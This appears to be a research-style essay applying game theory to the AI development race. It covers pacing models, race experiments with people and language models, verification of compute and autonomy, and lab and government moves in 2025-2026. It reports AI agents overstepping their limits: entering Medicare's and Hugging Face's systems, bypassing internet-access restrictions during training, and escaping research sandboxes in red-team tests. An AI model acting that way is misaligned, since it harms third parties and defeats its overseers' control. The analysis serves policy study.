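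At a hazard of 0.9, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma if their choices were permanent. But when they can see each other's progress and respond at once, neither can race alone for more than an instant. A firm that stops pacing therefore can't get the temptation payoff of 0.42 and instead gets 0.34, the payoff for mutual racing. The choice then resembles a stag hunt, because both firms prefer mutual pacing, worth 0.40, but race if each expects the other to.

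Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger can sustain pacing in this middle range. It can't do so below the lower cutoff, because there the firms prefer the punishment to pacing.

### Why a leader may let its follower catch up

In this model, the firm that is ahead may slow to the pace of progress in safety, rather than guard its lead, while its follower races to catch up. The follower's racing does no harm, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. Once the two are level, they have equal amounts to lose, and both can keep to that pace.

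In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the safety threshold, earning about 35 per cent more than its follower. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader. If it slows down and the follower goes on racing after catching up, the leader gets 0.340, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. If the follower then paces too, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. Slowing down therefore has the higher expected payoff if the leader thinks the follower is at least 17 per cent likely to reciprocate.

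A larger lead makes restraint less likely. If the leader earns more than about 2.4 times as much as its follower, waiting for the follower to catch up takes too long, so the leader races even if it is certain that the follower would then hold back. Roussel and colleagues found the reverse, because in their model a state that is far ahead expects to win anyway and pauses to make its victory safe. The results differ because a firm that earns money from its lead every day loses some of that income each day it waits, while a state that cares only about who finishes first loses little by waiting.

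Restraint can also stop being worthwhile if firms delay too long. Suppose two evenly matched firms are already above the safety threshold, again with a constant hazard of 0.9. Pausing is worthwhile only if safety can catch up before racing would have raised their profits by about 13 per cent. If they are further ahead of safety than that, they lose more by waiting, with the danger still present, than they gain from being safe afterwards.

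### When a rival can't see the latest model

Outsiders usually see a laboratory's models only after their release. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new model becomes public and begins to affect profits and risk. A firm can then race undetected during that lag. When its rival finds out, both race at full speed, so the rival never catches up.

The firms are therefore tempted to defect again. With a hazard of 0.9, secretly racing is worth 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4 × lag), compared with 0.40 for pacing. Racing becomes the better choice once the lag exceeds 0.61 units. By then, the cheating firm's lead lets it earn about 2.5 times as much as its rival for as long as both survive. The next table gives the longest lag at which the firms can still sustain pacing if the hazard is constant. The last column converts that lag to months, assuming that racing would double both firms' profits every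 year.

| Effective hazard | Longest lag (model units) | Longest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 10.5 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The figures in months only illustrate how strongly the result depends on the danger. The firms in the example discount the future very steeply, and more patient firms could tolerate a longer lag. In the middle range, the same danger and profits can produce either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how quickly each firm learns what the other has built. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however open the firms are. Even above the upper cutoff, both firms may still race when there is a lag, because a firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down while its rival races.

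Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, work inside their laboratories. The case for this is stronger than their model implies, because they assume that AI systems create no risk until release. OpenAI's agents, however, entered Medicare's portal and Hugging Face's systems during internal research and testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that laboratories use their most capable internal systems to speed up research, which affects what they can release later and when.

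The lag may also grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what laboratories would do with models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One researcher suggested that a laboratory might never release its best model and would instead sell smaller ones trained from it. A rival studying those smaller models would not be seeing an old version of the internal model, so it could not work out how far ahead the laboratory was.

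California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all involve reporting to regulators about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Disclosures about use matter most for judging autonomy, because a capable model that only drafts code is still a tool. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear. A laboratory could classify agents that run its daily operations as research and report nothing. A confidential report to a regulator also shortens the lag before a rival responds only if the rival learns enough from it to act.

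Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm worries that its rival may be a type that never stops. Two firms that are not of this type might trust each other and stop at the same moment. But if each firm would quickly learn whether the other had stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof, so neither stops first.

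With the parameters of the paper's main example, when each firm thinks its rival is only about 8 per cent likely to be sensible, the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive on average. If it takes more than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a sensible rival will soon see it and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse between rivals who deeply distrust each other. This result depends on stopping being permanent, since a firm that could resume would lose less by stopping first.

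### Checking computing power and checking autonomy

Most proposals for verifying restraint concern chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight regimes, whose methods include inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices on or beside chips, and audits of declared training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets three goals: finding computers used for AI, checking that known ones aren't running a large training run, and confirming that test results are genuine. It uses the amount of computing used in training as a proxy for danger because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to verify it directly.

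According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could already use power consumption to detect large training runs, at least roughly. Software can also classify what chips are doing when their owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other. One relies on security features built into chips, and two on devices attached to them. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect states could get round the chip-based methods until engineers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. All six are meant to check activities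 that use thousands of chips for months.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning everything that models receive and produce, including their use of other software, for signs of forbidden research. But users could disguise the work, and because running a model needs relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. A search for forbidden autonomy would face the same two problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what happened there, but the proposal doesn't address clusters that their owners never declared.

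*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or limit models while they run. One would certify that a model ran inside a protected part of a chip, which the paper describes as achievable in the near term. Another would prove mathematically that a stated computation produced a given output, but it still needs research. Neither method, nor a complete log of approvals, would show whether an engineer read the output before it took effect.

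The people in charge of those approvals would know if their company broke a limit on autonomy, so whistleblowers and interviews suit such a limit better than chip monitoring does. But a company that hands more work to agents employs fewer people who could report a breach. Rivals are therefore likely to discover a secret training run sooner than a secret decision to stop checking what agents do. Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning then implies that restraint on autonomy is more likely than restraint on training to be a prisoner's dilemma.

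This is less of a problem for businesses that advertise what they do. A hosting company gains customers by telling them that its agents repair faults in seconds, and its competitor hears about it the same day. Secrecy is useful mainly when agents work on something that the rival can't observe, such as AI research, intelligence or military planning.

### How far the assumptions matter

With more than two firms, restraint depends on the least cautious firm near the front. If a firm has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent. *Racing to Ruin* notes that its argument for stopping extends to more than two firms when every firm immediately sees everything the others do, which is harder to arrange among six firms than between two.

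Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster would hurt both firms and that both know how likely it is. If one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.9, the first races, and the second does too once they are level. If an accident ruined only the firm that caused it, the rival would pick up that firm's customers and might be glad to see it race.

In the model, safety improves without anyone investing in it, and faster safety progress favours restraint. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so firms facing a constant hazard of 0.3 move from deadlock into the range where pacing is possible. In the RAND model, however, safety research that lowered c could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The two results are compatible because research that makes racing less dangerous weakens the reason to hold back, while research that lets cautious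 firms advance faster reduces what they give up by holding back.

But someone has to pay for that research, and both firms benefit whoever does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. If the prize is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company that paid for its own safety work would therefore find pacing more expensive than Fudenberg and Koh allow for.

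The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also count only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of losses to society. If the law made each firm treat a disaster as a loss twice as large as its lost profits, a constant hazard of 0.3 would affect its choices as 0.6 does now. Because 0.6 is above the lower cutoff, the firms could then sustain pacing if they detected a breach quickly enough.

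## What do people and AI models do when they play these games?

Researchers have tested predictions like these by paying volunteers to play the games, by simulating large populations of players, and by giving language models the same choices.

The two colleagues who played Flood and Dresher's game in 1950 did not settle into constant defection, and neither do many later players of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2018 survey of such experiments by the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette, which found that a person's appetite for risk only weakly predicts whether they cooperate. The most common strategies resemble tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

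Larger groups do worse in a stag hunt. The economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found that players in large coordination games drift towards the safe choice, even though they would all earn more if everyone took the risky one. In the hosting example, the safe choice is to deploy agents, because a company that deploys doesn't depend on anyone else's restraint. Six companies that would all prefer to hold back may therefore fail to do so where two would succeed.

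### A simulated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that later experiments on AI races have used. As in the race described earlier, Unsafe developers move faster than Safe ones, 1.5 times as fast in the main examples, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Safe developers pay for their precautions.

Developers in the model's simulated population race in pairs. Some are always Safe, some are always Unsafe, and others start Safe and then copy their rival. The more profitable behaviour spreads because developers tend to copy those who earned more, rather than calculate a best reply.

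If the race is short, the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. If we count the prize as 1 and measure payoffs per unit of time, two Safe developers get 0.5 each. An always-Unsafe developer, which has a setback with probability p, gets 1.5(1 − p) against a Safe rival, and the rival gets almost nothing. Two Unsafe developers get 0.75(1 − p) each. Depending on p, these payoffs produce three of the games described earlier.

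| Risk of a setback | Game | What spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt, trust threshold above one half | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt, trust threshold below one half | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 per cent the dilemma zone, because developers there end up Unsafe although they would all earn more if all were Safe. It covers two problems. Up to 67 per cent, a developer gains by being Unsafe even against a Safe rival. Between 67 and 78 per cent, it does better by matching a Safe rival, but Safe behaviour can't spread through an evenly mixed population because it is the better choice only when most rivals are Safe too.

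Han and colleagues argue that, outside the dilemma zone, forcing developers to change course would do harm. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out people outside the race. Below a risk of 33 per cent, Unsafe development is best for the developers, but it might still be terrible for those people.

As the number of developers rises above two, the dilemma zone grows until no level of risk makes Safe behaviour spread in a short race. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that is Unsafe and wins.

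In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize. Safe developers and those who copy their rivals do much better. The dilemma can also reverse, so that developers play Safe even though all of them would earn more by taking risks.

Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hurt every developer in the race, not just the one that caused them. Sharing the harm doesn't change the boundaries of the zones in a short race, but it makes developers more willing to take risks in a long one. This would be expected if sharing shifts part of the harm from the developer that causes it to its rival, since a developer is deterred only by the harm it bears itself.

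### The same race with people

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of this race online, in the closest test so far of the prediction that harm deters players who would bear it themselves. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Each took the role of a company and saw its rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round. The winner's prize was 100 units, worth £2, and two players who tied split it. Only a player that won or tied risked a setback.

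The three groups of players differed only in the risk of a setback for a player who chose Unsafe in every round, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Based on the payoffs given earlier for this race, the next table shows which game each risk produces if both players choose one course at the start and keep to it. The last column gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Game | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices |
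|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deadlock | none | 64.0% |
| 60% | Stag hunt | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Stag hunt | 3% | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a player choosing a single course of action should be Safe unless it is about 97 per cent sure that its rival will be Unsafe. But people were Unsafe more than half the time, and no less often than when the maximum risk was 60 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at the higher risk, and the data did not support it.

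People chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often at the lowest risk, 10 per cent, but this is weak evidence of deterrence. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk and 43 per cent of the group at 90 per cent risk. Once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in Unsafe choices between the groups was no longer statistically clear.

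This doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore harm to themselves, because they chose afresh in every round and the risk built up gradually. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them is Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and runs only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so can expect about 99. If both have been Unsafe in four rounds, each can expect about 38, and a fifth Unsafe round raises that to 57 for a player whose rival doesn't respond. Each player therefore gains by being Unsafe in one more round than the other, but if both are Unsafe in every round, they can expect only about 7 each.

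Always choosing Unsafe was therefore very dangerous, but each additional Unsafe choice added only a little danger. Companies may also give agents autonomy in small steps. A hosting company that lets its agents install one more kind of repair without approval adds a little risk and may win some customers, even if full autonomy would not be worth the risk.

### Following a rival, or falling behind?

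The rival's last move predicted people's choices better than the level of risk did. In one of the simpler analyses by Fernández Domingos and Han, the odds that a person would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe as after the rival had played Safe. This resembles tit-for-tat behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand by a choice among six lotteries, again predicted almost nothing.

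The researchers had not planned to study the effect of the rival's last move, and the size of that effect depends on the method. The type of analysis they had registered in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Under that analysis, the association is weaker and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from two reckless players happening to meet.

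The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both had been Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which a player had been Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead no longer made that player more cautious. In earlier contest experiments that the paper reviews, people often took more risks when their chance of winning was low, which supports the general idea.

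### The same race with language models

Later in 2026, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time.

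Responses to risk differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the rates at each risk level for the five models the researchers break down this way, with people for comparison.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
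| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Greater risk deterred the Gemini models but had little effect on the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe in essentially every round at the lowest risk and in essentially none at the highest. This is close to the prediction from the table of games for a player that picks one course and keeps to it. None of the models in the table comes close to this pattern.

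People also varied much more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted each player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the people, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns. So a model that matches the human average may still be a poor substitute for a group of people.

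It is also doubtful that the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension on another model, the fairly small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of play only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. When the researchers showed it the consequences of each move, its Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent. Larger models may well do better, but the paper doesn't report the same test for the seven models it compares.

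Instructions affected the models' play much more than risk did. Pham and colleagues described the executive running each company in six ways, ranging from very cautious to very willing to gamble. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most willing to gamble raised a model's rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

The two OpenAI models also played races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The work of Han and colleagues would suggest a steady rise in Unsafe choices as players are added. Neither model showed one, though the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

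### Stories about high stakes

The benchmark by Cobben and colleagues covers all three main games, including chicken, which cannot arise in the race experiments. Its 1,535 scenarios describe dangers such as military escalation and election manipulation. Fifteen models each played both sides of every scenario once. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases. The table shows how often they did so in each game, with four of the models as examples.

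| Game | All 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% | 20% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 54% |

The average is highest in chicken. This fits the idea that the threat of a shared catastrophe encourages restraint, although the scoring also raises the average. In many of the chicken scenarios, one side giving way has as high a total as mutual restraint and counts as a success.

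The other two rows fit the theory less well. Restraint should be easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, and it was for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better in the prisoner's dilemma. They may have responded more to the moral tone of the stories than to the payoffs.

Cobben and colleagues found further evidence for this when they removed the stories. Given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91 per cent of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories also made the models less cooperative, lowering the rate of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. An AI adviser might therefore recommend restraint when an arms race is described in words but acceleration when it is given a table of payoffs.

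The researchers also added institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the rate of best outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points, partly because they led to more crashes in chicken. But the researchers simply described each institution in the prompt, so the models never had to decide whether to trust a mediator, as rival governments would have to do before relying on one.

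### Role-play

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides looser evidence from a game called Intelligence Rising. Players take the roles of the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to build AI that would transform society. The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, so it reflects how people imagined the race before the events of 2025 and 2026.

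The companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation was difficult and mostly happened when a government imposed it, by partnering with the companies or nationalising them. Deception was common even after the players agreed to slow down. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, since players who only wanted reassurance would have had little reason to cheat.

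Some results contradict the winner-takes-all models of the contest between states. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and stealing models or research secrets was among the most common moves. In other games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. *The Manhattan Trap* warns of this danger, though people in a role-play don't suffer the consequences of starting a war.

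Players also argued about autonomy. Those representing American companies often resisted their government's wish to use AI in autonomous weapons, then agreed in exchange for resources or policy changes.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base these patterns on what the three lead facilitators remember. The game is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so its design and the facilitators' memories may both favour dramatic endings. The findings are more useful for suggesting what could happen than for estimating how often it would happen.

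### From volunteers to boards and ministries

A volunteer in the race experiment stood to lose a bonus of two or three pounds. A setback at a real company could put thousands of people out of work, so its board has far more reason to be careful. Volunteers also had two minutes to make each choice and made it alone, whereas a board can consult engineers, lawyers and insurers, and try to negotiate with its rival. On the other hand, the volunteers bore any loss in full, but executives and ministers often don't.

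For these reasons, we can infer almost nothing about how often laboratories will be Unsafe from the fact that people were Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more informative. If a threefold or fourfold difference in bonuses changed behaviour, we could at least expect large liabilities to push companies in the same direction. But raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 per cent had a small and uncertain effect, which gives little support for that expectation. An experiment that made each Unsafe step costly might find a stronger effect.

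The race experiment also leaves much of the theory untested, because setbacks hurt only the player that caused them. It can't show whether people hold back to avoid harming a rival or the public. Decent people might do so even when their own payoffs give them no reason to. If they do, it is too pessimistic to predict that harm to others deters nobody in a single round.

The way language models play these games may be a poor guide to how a company's board would act, but it is direct evidence about decisions the board delegates to them. Suppose a hosting company lets an agent decide which repairs need an engineer's approval. The company's risk-taking could then depend on which model it bought and on a sentence in the model's instructions. Two companies with identical payoffs could behave quite differently, and neither could predict the other's behavior from the payoffs alone.

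## Which game fits what laboratories and governments did in 2025 and 2026?

In 2026 the leading AI laboratories and the governments of the United States and China had to decide whether to slow down, with far more at stake than the volunteers in the race experiment. Their actions are better evidence of the payoffs they think they face than their statements are. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, a laboratory would offer to slow down if its rivals did, because a deal that bound everyone would be better for it than a race. But in a prisoner's dilemma it would break the deal if nobody could catch it, while in a stag hunt it would keep the deal.

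### Actions that separate the games

The table shows what a laboratory would do in each game if it chose once and understood its payoffs.

| Action | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to slow down if rivals do | yes | yes | yes | no | slows down anyway |
| Accepts outside checks before rivals do | no | yes | no | no | no reason to refuse |
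| Keeps to a shared limit when unwatched | no | yes, if it trusts its rivals | no | no | yes |
| Pauses while rivals carry on | no | no | yes, if it gives way | no | yes |

A laboratory in a stag hunt can reassure its rivals by letting outsiders inspect it, and it loses little because it doesn't want to cheat. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it gains nothing from inspection because its rivals will race however much they trust it. Accepting inspection therefore suggests a stag hunt, but less clearly if the game is repeated. Firms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also need inspections to detect a breach, though each would want its rivals inspected too.

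A laboratory that pauses while its rivals carry on fits neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt. It pauses alone only if the harm it bears exceeds J + L, the joint gain plus the left-behind loss. Both amounts can change within weeks, so one pause shows only how the laboratory weighed them at the time.

### A pledge that came to depend on rivals

Until February, Anthropic had a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge in a new policy and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

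The old pledge made sense for a company in a harmony game. The new policy implies that when rivals are close, Anthropic would rather race than be the only one to stop. That rules out harmony and chicken, but not the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. The exception for a large lead resembles the result in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a state far ahead pauses because it will probably win anyway. A simpler explanation is that an unconditional promise to stop work is awkward for any company that needs to raise money.

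By June, Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, had called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Supporting a letter requires almost no sacrifice, so it is no better than a conditional pledge at showing which game applies.

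### Pauses after the break-ins

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after an agent in training bypassed its limits on internet access. This time it halted training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI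 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it also barred internet access.

OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which suggests it expected more harm from carrying on than from falling a few days behind. Suppose restarting at once carried a one-in-four chance of another break-in, which would cost the company 1 billion dollars in fines, repairs and lost customers. The expected loss is 250 million dollars, so an 11-day pause at 20 million a day is worth its total cost of 220 million. Once repairs have cut the chance to one in a hundred, the expected loss is only 10 million, and another day's pause is not worth it. The company would have been in a harmony game for 11 days and could then have returned to a prisoner's dilemma.

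Legal and public pressure could also explain the pauses. The FTC was investigating, and OpenAI had victims to notify. Fines and lost customers are part of borne harm, so this explanation doesn't change which game applies, but it affects how long restraint is likely to last. A laboratory that fears its own agents will pause again when they become more dangerous, but one that pauses because regulators are watching may not pause again once the regulators lose interest.

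The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the same pattern. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. A product like that harms the customers who buy it, and they can complain, sue or leave. A company might therefore withhold it whatever its rivals are doing, just as a carmaker would delay a car with bad brakes.

### September's offers to slow down

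On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Laboratories would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did, but did not commit to slowing down on its own.

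That is what the stag hunt predicts. Amodei also explained why a laboratory might prefer mutual restraint to a lead. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But most of that damage would fall on other people, so the laboratory's own payoffs might still favour racing. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown would let the laboratories keep their commercial advantage. That is true of any joint limit, and it is equally attractive in a prisoner's dilemma.

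Leaders at OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed with Dario Amodei within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Altman's promise is slightly more informative than Musk's post because OpenAI could later break it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioning that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security, according to an ETV Bharat report of 15 September. A company that thinks everyone will be careful out of self-interest sees something like a harmony game. But a company that is behind also has a commercial reason to oppose an agreement that would make it harder to catch up.

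Connor Martin, the Council on Foreign Relations fellow who analysed these replies, thinks the laboratories see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Their position fits a stag hunt at least as well, because in a prisoner's dilemma such an assurance would not be enough to make either of them slow down.

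The headline of a commentary by Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, has the same ambiguity. Not going first is the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt when trust is low.

Commercial history supports the more pessimistic reading. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep genetic research from advancing faster than scientists understood its risks, with Boeing's 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died in crashes that also cost the company heavily. So a company that underestimates a risk can race ahead even when it will suffer some of the harm itself.

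Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Because such a delay is costly, it is better evidence than a statement of agreement. But AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI was under investigation, so the company may have had financial reasons to wait.

### Washington refuses a slowdown

President Trump rejected the laboratories' calls. Homeland Security Newswire attributes his refusal to a fear of losing ground to China. A government could have that fear in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock.

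His speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November is more informative. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. A government in a deadlock would likewise reject limits even if they also bound China. Trump might think the benefits of mutual acceleration outweigh its risks, since he called the technology "almost completely good" in the same speech. Or he may object to international regulators more than to restraint itself, in which case the speech is weak evidence of how he ranks the outcomes.

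The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, fits that second reading. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

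A voluntary accord could reassure companies in a stag hunt, but this one does not limit the pace of development, so they had little to lose by signing. Signing may also have helped them avoid binding rules, which would make it worthwhile in any of the games.

### What the United States and China agreed

In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House expected the first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

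China would have reason to welcome such talks in almost any of the games. Amodei puts American laboratories up to a year ahead of Chinese ones, and a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down or shares what it knows. Xi has also urged countries to build on open-source AI and said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He was calling for wider access, which would narrow the American lead, rather than for restraint.

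US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks before the November summit aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Preventing misunderstandings is most useful in a stag hunt, where a mistaken fear can start a race. But countries that intended to race would still want a warning if an agent was loose in their networks, so the channel doesn't show that they want to slow down.

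The most relevant agreement is about autonomy. On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully, as saying that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Using a drone that picks its own target might not count as a "major" action. China's state news agency reported a more general statement from Xi, who wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

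This may be a harmony game rather than a successful stag hunt. A president has strong reasons not to let a machine decide to start a war, whatever the other side does. If both leaders would keep that decision for themselves anyway, they lose nothing by saying so together. Either country would give better evidence of mutual restraint by giving up an autonomous weapon it wanted or letting the other check its command systems.

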